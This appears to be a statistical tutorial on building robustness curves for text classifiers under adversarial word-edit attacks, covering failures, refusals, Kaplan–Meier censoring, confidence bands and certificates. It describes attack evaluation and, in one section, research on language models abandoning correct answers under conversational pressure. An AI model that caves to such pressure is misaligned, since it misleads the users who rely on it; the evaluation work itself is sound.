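| True label | the label from the test set |
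| Unedited prediction | the classifier's answer before any edit |
| Flipped | yes or no |
| Edits at flip | the fewest edits in a successful version; blank if there was no flip |
| Budget reached | the largest edit budget at which the search finished |
| Reason for stopping | for example flip, cap, no replacements left, time, queries or refusal |
| Queries | every request that the search sent |
| Random seed | the number that lets someone repeat the attack's random choices |

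It is worth keeping the edited text as well, so that people can check its label later.

"Edits at flip" is the number of edits made when the classifier first gives a wrong answer. Some attacks continue past that point. For instance, Lei and colleagues' search stops only once the wrong label's probability exceeds 70%, so its final edit count can be higher than K.

A report should state how it counts queries. In their benchmark of decision models, Lan and colleagues average over all completed searches, successful or not, and count repeated requests even when the answer comes from a cache. Counted this way, TextFooler averaged 329 queries per sample, and Charmer, a character-level attack, averaged 5,756. Averaging over only the successful searches would leave out the queries used in failed searches.

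Texts without a flip fall into four groups, which give different information about K:

| Status | What happened | K |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | The classifier was wrong before any edit, so there was no attack | 0 |
| Failed | The search finished at the cap without a flip | more than the cap B, for this attack |
| Timed out | Time or queries ran out before a flip or the cap | more than the budget reached, which may be 0 |
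| Refused | The classifier gave no label | unknown until the tester sets a rule |

A greedy search can also run out of replaceable words before it reaches the cap. The attack has then failed on that text, and raising the cap would not help it succeed.

Software doesn't always separate these groups. TextAttack has result types for successful, failed, skipped and "maximized" attacks, but none for timeouts or refusals, so the tester has to record separately why an attack stopped. PivotAttack can also stop early to save queries. It first hides random words in a few copies of the text and stops if the label looks too stable. Recording such a text as a failure at the cap would make the classifier look more robust than the evidence warrants, because the attack did no real search at any budget.

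The report should also include texts that the tester leaves out in advance. Liang and colleagues sampled only sentences with more than ten tokens from one set of film-review sentences, because some shorter ones had too few words to attack within the study's percentage limit.

### Reruns and refusals

A classifier built on a large language model may give different answers to the same text. Some of its answers would therefore change without any edit, and it is easy to mistake these changes for effects of the attack.

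Lan and colleagues tested how often the decision model Jev makes errors without any edits by resending each request it had initially answered correctly eight more times. Between 1% and 10% of requests produced at least one error in eight of the 16 task groups, and none did in the rest. For simulated driving decisions the rate was 3.2%, the same as TextFooler's raw success rate on that group. The comparison is slightly unfair to TextFooler, because the reruns gave each request eight chances of an error, while the attack submitted one final text. Still, none of TextFooler's successes on the driving decisions passed the study's label check.

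The danger is greater during the search. If a classifier gives a wrong answer once in n queries for reasons unrelated to the edits, the chance of at least one such error in q independent queries is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^q. With one error in 200 queries and a search of 329 queries, the chance is 81%. A search that stops at the first wrong answer would record such an error as a flip.

To guard against this, the tester can send each unedited text an odd number of times before the attack, say five, and set K to 0 if most answers are wrong. After an apparent flip, the tester can send the edited text five times too, and resume the search unless most answers are wrong. Confirming flips matters even more when the tester keeps the smallest count from several runs, because each run is another chance for a stray error to set the minimum. Beside the curve, the tester should report the share of unedited texts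 whose answer changed at least once.

Language models may also decline to answer. Liang and colleagues left refused inputs out of their evaluation of language models. This is simple, but it changes which texts the result describes. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 unedited texts and, at some budget, is wrong on 45 of the other 90. Dropping the refusals gives a misclassification rate of 50%. Counting them as errors gives 55%, and counting them as correct gives 45%. Refusals may also cluster among violent or sexual texts, which are often the texts a content filter is meant to catch.

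An edit can also make the classifier refuse to label a text, and the tester has to decide beforehand whether that counts as a flip. This depends on what the deployed system does with a text that has no label. If a spam filter delivers such messages, a refusal lets the spam through and should count. If it holds them for a person to check, the attack has not succeeded.

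## Building the curve from the per-text results

Once every text has its row of results, the curve can be computed by counting texts, using the same formula as before, M(k) = (number of texts with K ≤ k) / N. Statisticians call this an empirical cumulative distribution, because it gives the share of observed values at or below each point. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) describes its robustness curve in the same way, as the distribution of the shortest distances from inputs to a wrong answer.

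The work takes four steps:

1. Give every text its value of K, with infinity for a failure.
2. Sort the values from smallest to largest.
3. For each budget from zero to the cap, count the values at or below it and divide by N.
4. Plot the shares as steps.

Any value above the cap would give the same curve as infinity, provided the search ran all the way to the cap.

Counting perturbations at or below the budget, rather than strictly below it, matters more for text than for images. Dong and colleagues build their image curves by counting the perturbations smaller than each budget, which is harmless because a pixel perturbation almost never equals the budget exactly. Edits come in whole numbers, so the same rule would shift a text curve one edit to the right. The value plotted at three edits would be M(2), and the clean error would no longer appear at k = 0.

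### Two classifiers and 20 texts

In a hypothetical test, classifiers A and B label the same 20 texts, and the attack may make up to ten edits. Both misclassify the same two texts before any edits.

| Result | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any edit (K = 0) | 2 texts | 2 texts |
| Edits to flip, one number per flipped text | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 |
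| Failures | 3 texts | 12 texts |

The six texts that flip for B also flip for A. Counting gives both curves:

| Edit budget k | A: texts wrong | A: M(k) | B: texts wrong | B: M(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10% | 2 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 6 | 30% | 6 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 40% | 8 | 40% |
| 4 | 10 | 50% | 8 | 40% |
| 5 | 12 | 60% | 8 | 40% |
| 6 | 14 | 70% | 8 | 40% |
| 7 | 15 | 75% | 8 | 40% |
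| 8 | 16 | 80% | 8 | 40% |
| 9 | 17 | 85% | 8 | 40% |
| 10 | 17 | 85% | 8 | 40% |

The curves are identical up to three edits. After that, A's rises to 85% while B's stays at 40%. A tester who published only M(3) would have to call the two classifiers equally robust.

Reporting a single point on the curve used to be common. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one perturbation size, and five more gave results for a few sizes.

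### Keeping the failures in

Neither curve should reach 100%, because texts on which the attack failed still count in the total. A has three failures among its 20 texts, so its curve levels off at 85%. B has 12 failures, so its curve levels off at 40%.

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, use the same construction for detectors of watermarks, the statistical marks that some language models leave in their text. For each text, they take the smallest distortion that flips the detector's decision, or infinity if no distortion does. They plot the share of all N texts whose decision flips at or below each level of distortion, so the curve stays below 100% if some decisions never flip.

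The tempting mistake is to plot only the flipped texts. For A and B, that gives very different curves:

| Edit budget k | A: all texts | A: flipped only | B: all texts | B: flipped only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 13% | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 30% | 67% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| 6 | 70% | 80% | 40% | 100% |
| 9 | 85% | 100% | 40% | 100% |

B withstood the attack on 12 of 18 texts, yet the flipped-only curve makes it look as if B misclassifies every text after three edits. The curve would be the same if the attack had flipped those six texts out of 6,000. Any flipped-only curve reaches 100% as long as the attack succeeds at least once, so its right end doesn't measure the classifier's robustness. The curve describes how many edits the successful attacks used.

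This can easily happen by accident, because a results file usually has a blank where there was no flip. The cumulative-distribution function in Matplotlib, a plotting library for Python, raises an error when values are missing. The documentation suggests deleting them or replacing them with plus or minus infinity, depending on what they mean. Deleting the failures produces the flipped-only curve. Minus infinity would count them as texts the classifier got wrong before any edit, and B's curve would start at 70%. Plus infinity is the right replacement for failures, because the function keeps them in the total and the curve ends below 100%.

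Texts the classifier got wrong before any edits have the same blank, because the attack never touched them, but their value should be zero. If a script fills every blank with plus infinity, it counts these errors as texts that withstood the attack, and B's curve starts at 0% and ends at 30%.

A main curve with a sensible cap on the edit budget will normally end below 100%. In image research, Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on every input, which suits the separate large-budget runs that check for a broken attack. They also accept a bounded version, in which any adversarial example beyond a threshold counts as a failure, as long as the report states the threshold.

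### All texts or only the correct ones

M(k) is a share of all the texts, while the attack success rate F(k) is a share of those that the classifier initially got right. Rearranging the earlier formula for F(k), with e for the clean error M(0), gives

M(k) = e + (1 − e) × F(k)

At the cap, the attack has flipped 15 of A's 18 initially correct texts, so F(10) = 83.3% and M(10) = 10% + 90% × 83.3% = 85%. For B, F(10) is 33.3% and M(10) is 40%.

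TextAttack's documentation gives the counts from a real run. The run used DeepWordBug, an attack that makes small changes to the characters in words, against a recurrent network trained on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews.

| Group | Texts |
|---|---|
| Tested | 200 |
| Wrong before any edit | 43 |
| Attacked | 157 |
| Flipped | 128 |
| Failures | 29 |

The attack success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%. The misclassification rate is (43 + 128)/200, or 85.5%. The formula gives the same result, since 21.5% + 78.5% × 81.5% = 85.5%. Robust accuracy is the remaining 14.5%.

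The counts also help a reader catch errors. The phrase "157 successful attacks" appears further down the same page, but 157 is the number of attempts. The counts give only the two ends of the curve, 21.5% on the left and 85.5% on the right. The shape in between depends on how many edits each flip took. TextAttack can write each result to a file, so a tester who keeps that file can draw the rest of the curve.

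Names for the two rates vary. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a library that tests image models, calls performance after an attack "robust" when it is measured on all samples and "adversarial" when it is measured only on the samples that were initially classified correctly. In these terms, the TextAttack run has a robust accuracy of 14.5% and an adversarial accuracy of 18.5% (29/157).

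HEART suggests subtracting either figure from clean accuracy to see how well a model withstands the attack. Subtracting robust accuracy gives 78.5% − 14.5% = 64%, which is the share of all texts that the attack flipped. Subtracting adversarial accuracy gives 60%, which doesn't correspond to a share of the texts because the two figures have different denominators. If the attack had flipped nothing, adversarial accuracy would be 100% and the calculated drop would be −21.5 points.

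Even a single paper can define the rate in two ways. The background section of *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* defines attack success over all test examples, but its experiments section uses only the correctly classified ones. On IMDB film reviews, one classifier had a clean accuracy of 92.3%, and TextFooler's success rate against it was 99.0%. An attack on this classifier can turn at most 92.3% of all reviews from correct to incorrect, so the 99.0% must be a share of the correctly classified reviews, unless it also counts the initial errors as successes.

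With a clean error that low, the choice hardly matters, since 99.0% success means 99.1% misclassification. It matters much more when clean errors are common or differ between classifiers. The 2019 image benchmark by Dong and colleagues contains a matching pair in each direction, all at the same pixel budget. In the first two rows of the table, the attacker prepared the images on a different model. In the last two, the attacker had full access to the classifier.

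| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Misclassification | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% | 73.6% | 26.4% | 13.3% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 57.5% | 42.5% | 13.3% |
| PGD-AT | 87.3% | 56.0% | 44.0% | 35.9% |
| ADP | 94.1% | 56.0% | 44.0% | 40.5% |

The success rates are calculated from the two accuracies, assuming the attack didn't accidentally correct any initial errors. TRADES and Convex are equally robust by attack success rate, but Convex's error rate under attack is 16 percentage points higher. When two classifiers have the same F(k), the gap between their values of M(k) is the gap in clean error multiplied by 1 − F(k). Here that is 18.6 × 0.867, or 16.1 points. PGD-AT and ADP have the same error rate under attack, but ADP classifies more images correctly before the attack, and the attack causes it to misclassify more of them.

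A report that gives the number of texts in each group lets readers work out both M(k) and F(k).

Those numbers depend on how the software picks its texts. By default, TextAttack takes the first ten texts in the data set without shuffling them, so if the file is sorted by label, all ten may have the same one. Two other settings change what the total means:

- **Attack N texts, not counting skipped ones.** At a clean accuracy of 78.5%, attacking 200 texts means going through about 255. The tester has to add the 55 or so skipped texts back into N. Dividing the flips by 200 gives F(k), not M(k).
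- **Continue until there are N successes.** This setting is handy for collecting examples of flipped texts. But a run that stops at 100 successes always has 100 flips, whether it took 120 texts or 1,200, so the number of texts it went through is essential.

### Drawing the curve

A few choices decide whether readers can take the right numbers off the plot:

- **Use steps.** The line should rise at each whole number of edits and then stay level until the next. SciPy, a scientific library for Python, draws empirical distributions this way by default. A sloping line between A's values at three and four edits would suggest a 45% error rate at three and a half edits, a budget that doesn't exist. Some plotting styles put the jump before the number instead of at it, which makes the classifier look weaker than it is.
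- **Show the clean error at k = 0.** The first rise lies on top of the vertical axis, where it is easy to miss. Starting the horizontal axis slightly to the left of zero, or putting a dot at the clean error, makes it visible.
- **Mark the cap and end the line there.** Extending B's line to 15 edits would imply that somebody had tested it with 15. Two curves with different caps need separate marks.
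- **Run the vertical axis from 0% to 100%.** If the axis stops at 40%, B's curve seems to go all the way to the top.
- **State the number of texts and of failures.** With 20 texts, each one moves the curve by five percentage points, which a reader can't tell from the percentages alone. A short label at the end of each line is enough, such as "12 of 20 not flipped".
- **Say which way up the curve is.** Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plot the share of images whose smallest known adversarial perturbation is larger than the budget. This is 1 − M(k), so their curve starts at clean accuracy and falls. Both versions contain the same information, but a line that ends at 15% is bad news on one plot and good news on the other.

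If the budget is a percentage of the words, each text needs a percentage in place of K. When the budget rounds up to a whole number of edits, a text with W words can be flipped as soon as the budget exceeds (K − 1)/W. The perturbation rate, K/W, is higher than this threshold. For example, an 11-word text that flips after two edits can be flipped with any budget above 9.1%, but its perturbation rate is 18%. A curve of perturbation rates would show this text as correct at a 10% budget, which already allows the two edits.

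A histogram of K is a useful addition to the curve. It has one bar for each number of edits, and each bar shows the height of the matching step, which is hard to judge by eye on a steep curve. It also needs a bar at zero for the initial errors and a separate bar at the far right for the failures. For B, the failure bar shows 12 texts and no other bar shows more than two, which clearly distinguishes B from a classifier that always misclassifies a text after three edits.

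The histogram can also reveal a classifier that is overfitted to one edit budget. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for image classifiers trained to withstand changes up to a chosen size. On two of four data sets, the slope changed at about that size, possibly because training had pushed the inputs' distances to a wrong answer only just past it. If developers had trained a text classifier against attacks of up to three edits, a cluster of flips at four would raise the same suspicion.

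## Searches that stopped early, sampling error and repeated runs

We could compute the curves for classifiers A and B by counting, because every search continued until the label flipped or the search reached the cap. But a query limit, a timeout or a percentage cap can stop the search on one text after two edits and on another after nine. If a search stops this way before the label flips, statisticians call the text censored, because the tester knows only a lower limit on its K.

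If a search flips the label first and then restores original words, stopping it early gives an upper limit on K rather than a lower limit. For example, if TextHacker runs out of queries with nine words still changed, K is at most nine. The methods below handle only lower limits.

### Limits on the attacker and limits on the tester

Suppose a forum locks an account after 100 rejected posts, so an attacker gets 100 queries. If a text's predicted label hasn't flipped by then, the attack on it counts as a failure. The query limit is part of the threat model, so the horizontal axis should show queries. If it shows edits instead, the caption should say "within 100 queries".

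The same 100-query limit might exist only because the tester had limited computing power and time. A real attacker could continue, so the outcome beyond 100 queries is missing data rather than a failed attack.

A percentage cap can also reflect either a limit on the attacker or a limit on the search. If an attacker can't change more than 10% of the words without being caught, the curve should be plotted against the percentage of words changed. If the tester chose 10% only to keep the searches short, a 20-word text is censored at two edits and a 100-word text at ten.

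The best remedy for a missing value is usually to resume the search, because the text is still available, whereas a patient who moves away during a medical study may never be found. If resuming every stopped search would take too much computation, the tester can resume a random sample of them. If none can be resumed, the tester has to estimate the curve.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The standard estimate comes from Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), whose examples include patients who drop out of a study and vacuum tubes that break before they wear out. According to *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*, the two worked on the problem separately as graduate students at Princeton, and a journal editor advised them to merge their manuscripts.

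The method takes one edit count at a time. At each count j, it uses only the texts still in the search and finds the share that gets through without flipping. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated share still unflipped:

S(k) = product over all j ≤ k of (1 − d_j / n_j)

Here n_j is the number of texts that had not flipped before j edits and whose search covered j edits, and d_j is the number of those texts that flipped at exactly j edits. The estimated attack success rate F(k) is 1 − S(k).

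In an invented example, a classifier initially gets ten texts right. One text flips at one edit and another at two. Three searches then stop early, having completed a budget of two edits without a flip. Three more texts flip at three, four and six edits, and the last two searches reach the cap of ten edits without a flip.

| Edits | Still in the search | Flips | Share that gets through | Unflipped so far | Searches that stop here |
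|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 64% | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 48% | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 32% | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 2/2 | 32% | 2 |

An estimated 68% of the texts flip within ten edits. Each of the first two flips lowers the unflipped share by 10 points, but each later flip lowers it by 16, because the five remaining texts also represent the three whose searches stopped after two edits. Those three still count at two edits because their searches finished that budget. Kaplan and Meier break ties the same way, placing deaths before losses.

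Simpler treatments of the same ten texts give very different answers:

| Treatment | Flipped within ten edits |
|---|---|
| Count all five unflipped texts as robust | 5/10 = 50% |
| Drop the three that stopped at two edits | 5/7 = 71% |
| Drop all five unflipped texts | 5/5 = 100% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 68% |

Dropping only the searches that stopped early comes close here by luck, but Kaplan and Meier give an example in which it fails badly. It has 100 items on a two-year test and 1,000 on a one-year test. In the first year, 820 of the 1,100 items fail. In the second, 15 of the 30 items left in the two-year test fail. Their method gives a two-year survival of 280/1,100 × 15/30, or 12.7%. Ignoring the 250 items still working when their one-year test ended gives 15/850, or 1.8%.

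A tester can also give a range that requires no assumptions. In the ten-text example, the three texts whose searches stopped early might all have flipped by ten edits, or none might have, so the true share for these ten texts is between 50% and 80%. When such a range is narrow, the choice of method hardly matters.

The missing values also make the estimate less precise. Kaplan and Meier's variance formula gives the 68% a standard error of 18 points, about the same as from six or seven completely searched texts. The estimate has to end at ten edits, the largest budget that any search finished. Beyond that, the flipped share could be anywhere from 68% to 100%.

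The earlier formula converts this estimate of F(k) into the misclassification curve. If the classifier had misclassified two other texts before any edits, M(10) would be 16.7% + 83.3% × 68% = 73.3%.

### Why text length matters

The estimator assumes that texts whose searches stopped early would have flipped at the same rate as those still being searched. Kaplan and Meier warn that this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny". In text attacks, differences in text length often make it false, and the direction of the error depends on the limit that stopped the search.

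A percentage cap stops short texts first. These probably flip after fewer edits than long ones, because each word carries more of the evidence, so the estimate comes out too low. A query limit tends to stop long texts first. TextFooler makes its deletion queries before it changes any words, so a 200-query limit would end the search on a 215-word review before the first edit. If long texts need more edits, the estimate comes out too high.

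In a hypothetical test with a 10% cap on edits, the classifier initially labels all 200 texts correctly. Half of the texts have 20 words and half have 100.

| | Short texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Largest budget searched | 2 edits | 10 edits |
| Flipped within 2 edits | 40 | 10 |
| Flipped within 5 edits | unknown | 37 |

After two edits, 75% of all texts are unflipped. Of the 90 long texts still in the search, 63 are still unflipped after three more edits, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share flipped within five edits is 1 − 0.75 × 0.7, or 47.5%. If an uncapped search would have flipped 80 of the short texts within five edits, the correct figure is (80 + 37)/200, or 58.5%.

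The flips and stopping points alone aren't enough to detect this problem because, as Kaplan and Meier point out, a model in which the two are independent can always reproduce such data. They recommend splitting the sample by a variable related to the stopping, making a separate estimate for each group, and averaging the estimates, weighted by the groups' initial sizes. For text attacks, the obvious variable is text length.

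Splitting the texts into groups works when some texts in every group get a long search, as may happen with timeouts. It doesn't help here, because no short text was searched beyond two edits. The tester can either report that between 38.5% and 68.5% of the texts would flip within five edits, or resume the search on some of the short texts.

### Survival analysis of language models in conversation

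Researchers have also applied these methods, known as survival analysis, to large language models. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) measured how long models stick to a correct answer under pressure. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 700 questions from 39 subjects. They then tried to talk each model out of its answer with up to eight follow-up messages, such as "Are you sure?", a claim to expertise or a suggested wrong answer.

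Li and colleagues treated the first wrong answer as the event and censored conversations that were still correct after eight follow-ups. They kept only conversations that began with a correct answer, so the share that had failed by each turn corresponds to F(k), not M(k). The data contained 36,951 turns.

Three kinds of model were fitted to predict when a conversation would fail. A Cox model multiplies the hazard by a factor for each feature of the conversation. The hazard is the chance that a conversation fails at the next turn, given that it hasn't failed so far. An accelerated failure time model lengthens or shortens the time to failure instead. A random survival forest combines many decision trees.

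| Model | C-index | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 to 0.868 | 0.343 to 0.344 |
| Accelerated failure time | 0.869 to 0.874 | 0.175 to 0.187 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

The C-index measures how well a model ranks conversations by time to failure, with 0.5 for random order and 1 for a perfect ranking. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

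The large gap in Brier scores may not be real. It appears mostly in the later rounds, and in the eighth, one accelerated failure time model scores 0.000, which would mean perfect predictions. But Li and colleagues tested an early-warning system on 140 held-out conversations, 52 of which never failed, and a model with a C-index of 0.87 could hardly identify all 52 with certainty. The calculation for that round probably left these conversations out or counted them as failures.

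The warning system, built on an accelerated failure time model, raised an alert before the wrong answer in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed. It also raised an alert in 19% of the conversations that didn't fail.

A sharp change in meaning from one message to the next greatly increased the risk of a wrong answer, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. More total change over a conversation appeared to protect the model, and was associated with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long in the accelerated failure time analysis. That result could be partly circular, because the analysis uses totals for whole conversations, and a conversation that fails early has little time to accumulate change. The Cox models, which compare conversations at the same turn, also associate more total change with lower risk, so circularity may not be the whole explanation.

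The framework carries over to edit counts if edits replace turns and the cap replaces the eight-turn limit. A tester should predict K only from things known before the attack, such as the text's length or the classifier's initial confidence, to avoid the circularity. The number of queries used would predict K very well, but only because longer searches use more queries. The hazard also means something different for edits, because it depends on the quality of the search as well as on the classifier.

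Because all the conversations had the same limit, a plain count would give the same survival curve as the Kaplan–Meier estimator. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with eight language models, for which the same is true. In 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward at once or wait for a larger one, and it gave in early in 14,025 of them. Survival analysis is useful in such studies because it can relate the hazard to other variables.

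The hazard model that Bogdanov and colleagues used suits edits well, because it treats time as whole steps. It is an ordinary logistic regression with one row for each agent at each step. For text attacks, it could be

log(h(k) / (1 − h(k))) = a_k + b × length

where h(k) is the chance that a text flips at k edits if it hasn't flipped before, a_k is a separate constant for each edit count, and b is the effect of length. A text that flips at three edits supplies three rows (no, no, yes), and one that stops at two supplies two (no, no). The ten invented texts would supply 42 rows with five flips. With length in the model, stopping has to be unrelated to K only among texts of the same length.

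### Sampling error at one budget

Even if every search finishes, another 200 texts from the same source would give a somewhat different curve. If the classifier is wrong on 80 of 200 texts at some budget, the measured misclassification rate is 40%, and a confidence interval gives a plausible range for the rate in the whole source.

The textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), gives 33.2% to 46.8% here, but it is unreliable near 0% and 100%. With no errors in 200 texts, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that a larger sample can make the interval less reliable. When the true rate is 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

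For samples of up to 40, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which they trace to Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, or the similar Jeffreys interval. For larger samples, they prefer a slightly simpler formula that gives nearly the same result. With X errors among N texts, p = X/N and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(X + z²/2) / (N + z²) ± z√N / (N + z²) × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4N))

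For 80 errors in 200 texts, this gives 33.5% to 46.9%. For no errors in 200, it gives 0% to 1.9%, which is much more sensible. For an attack success rate, N is the number of attacked texts rather than the total number of texts.

### A band for the whole curve

A 95% interval at each budget doesn't give 95% confidence in the whole curve, since every budget is another chance to miss. A confidence band is wide enough to contain the entire true curve with the stated probability. The simplest one follows from an inequality that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956), in *Asymptotic Minimax Character of the Sample Distribution Function*, proved with an unspecified constant. Without the constant, nobody could calculate a width from it. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved the version in use today:

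P(largest gap between the measured and true curves > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

Le Boudec (2026) has since given a simpler proof in *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky--Kiefer--Wolfowitz--Massart Inequality*. Setting the right-hand side of the inequality to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2N)), or 9.6 percentage points for 200 texts.

| Texts | 95% Wilson interval when 40% are wrong | 95% band for the whole curve |
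|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.9% to 61.3% | ±30.4 points |
| 200 | 33.5% to 46.9% | ±9.6 points |
| 1,000 | 37.0% to 43.1% | ±4.3 points |

Halving the width of the band takes four times as many texts, and a band of ±5 points takes 738.

The band has the same width everywhere, so it is wider than necessary near 0% and 100%. With a cap of five edits, the curve has only six points, so a tester can calculate a Wilson interval for each and allow each interval a sixth of the 5% error rate, using z = 2.64. For a clean error of 20 in 200, the Wilson interval runs from about 5.7% to 17.0%, while the band runs from 0.4% to 19.6%. At 40%, the Wilson intervals are only slightly narrower than the band.

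Neither method applies directly to a Kaplan–Meier curve with early stops, which has less information at larger budgets. Bitouzé, Laurent and Massart (1999), in *A Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz type inequality for the Kaplan-Meier estimator*, give a corresponding inequality for that case.

### Resampling the texts

Some quantities have no convenient formula, such as the smallest budget at which the curve reaches 50%. The bootstrap, which Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced, can estimate their sampling error from the results file:

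1. Draw N texts at random from the N in the file, replacing each one before the next draw. Some texts will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Build the curve from these texts and calculate the quantity of interest.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results serve as a 95% interval.

Efron uses a proportion as the simplest example and recovers the usual standard error, which is 3.5 points for 40% of 200 texts. A bootstrap interval has the same weakness as the textbook one. If no text in the file flipped, no resample will contain a flipped text, and the interval will have zero width.

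Each draw should take a text together with all of its results. If a tester attacks 200 texts three times each, the 600 results aren't independent, and treating them as if they were shrinks the Wilson interval at 40% from about ±6.7 points to ±3.9. If all three runs gave identical results, the extra two would add no information.

Li and colleagues' conversation study has a similar problem. Its standard errors for the Cox models allow for correlation between turns in the same conversation, but not for the fact that the nine models tested answered the same questions. If one model is easily talked out of its answer to a question, the others may be too, so the standard errors may be too small. Resampling whole questions would account for this.

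### Combining repeated runs

Many attacks make random choices, so a second run with a new seed can flip different texts. Here are the edits to flip for five invented texts in three runs with a cap of five:

| Text | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 3 | none |
| Fourth | none | none | 3 |
| Fifth | none | none | none |

Each run flips two of the five texts within three edits, so the average misclassification rate over runs is 40%. But four of the texts flip within three edits in at least one run, so the rate is 80% if we count every text that flips in any run.

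The 40% applies to an attacker who runs the attack once, and the 80% to one who runs it three times, using three sets of queries, and keeps whatever works. The second figure depends on the number of runs. If a text flips in 30% of runs, the chance of at least one flip is 66% in three runs and 97% in ten. A report that counts a flip in any run should therefore state the number of runs, and a fair comparison of two classifiers requires the same number for both.

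To average over runs, the tester should build a curve for each run and average the curves' heights at each budget. Averaging K for each text first doesn't work, because the third text has no K in one of its runs. Plotting the separate curves faintly behind the average shows how much the results vary with the seed. The bootstrap over texts doesn't show this variation if it reuses the same three runs.

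### Combining datasets

With several datasets, a tester can pool all the texts or average the datasets' curves. The two can even rank classifiers differently. Suppose that a tester attacks classifiers C and D on 900 film reviews and 100 news stories, with these misclassification rates at three edits:

| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (900 texts) | 30% | 40% |
| News stories (100 texts) | 80% | 50% |
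| All texts pooled | 35% | 41% |
| Average of the two curves | 55% | 45% |

C looks more robust in the pooled results and D in the average. Pooling weights every text equally, so it suits a test set whose mix matches what the classifier will see in use. Averaging weights every dataset equally, so it suits datasets that represent equally important tasks and whose sizes are arbitrary. If the tester knows that news will make up 30% of the traffic, an average weighted to match is better than either, and gives 45% for C and 43% for D.

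Averaging also gives small datasets more influence on the sampling error. For C, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the pooled rate and 2.1 for the average, mostly because of the 100 news stories.

If some searches stopped early, the tester should make a separate Kaplan–Meier estimate for each dataset and then combine the estimates, since one dataset may have longer texts, whose searches reach the query limit sooner. Each dataset needs a reasonable number of texts, because Kaplan and Meier found that averages of estimates from very small samples tend to be biased. Whatever weights the tester uses to combine the estimates, the report should show a curve for each dataset, so that readers with a different mix of texts can reweight them.

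## How far the measured curve can be from the true one

The true curve is the curve a perfect search would produce under the same edit rules. A confidence band doesn't show how far the measured curve is from the true one, because testing more texts doesn't improve the search. A tester can bound the true curve using flips that attacks find and proofs that no flip exists.

### A band around the true curve

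If an attack flips a text with three edits, the true K is at most three, and anyone can check this on the edited text. A failed attack sets no limit on K, because another search might succeed. The attack's curve is therefore a lower bound on the true M(k) for the tested texts, as long as the edited texts keep their labels and the flips aren't random changes in the classifier's answers. For this bound, a search that stopped early should count as a failure. A Kaplan–Meier estimate is not a lower bound, because it adds flips that no search found.

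A certificate instead gives a lower bound on K. If a proof covers a text up to two edits, the true K is at least three. The share of texts without a certificate at budget k is therefore an upper bound on M(k), as long as it includes the texts the classifier got wrong before any edits. A text without a certificate may still be robust, because the proof method may be too weak to show it.

In an invented test, two attacks search for flips in ten texts with a cap of four edits, and a proof method certifies what it can:

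| Text | Greedy search | Beam search | Smallest count | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | wrong before any edit |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 edits |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 edits |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 edits |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 edit |
| 6 | none | 3 | 3 | 1 edit |
| 7 | 4 | none | 4 | 1 edit |
| 8 | none | none | none | 2 edits |
| 9 | none | none | none | 3 edits |
| 10 | none | none | none | 4 edits |

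Counting at each budget gives the band:

| Edit budget k | Greedy search | Beam search | Smallest count (lower bound) | No certificate (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 70% | 90% |

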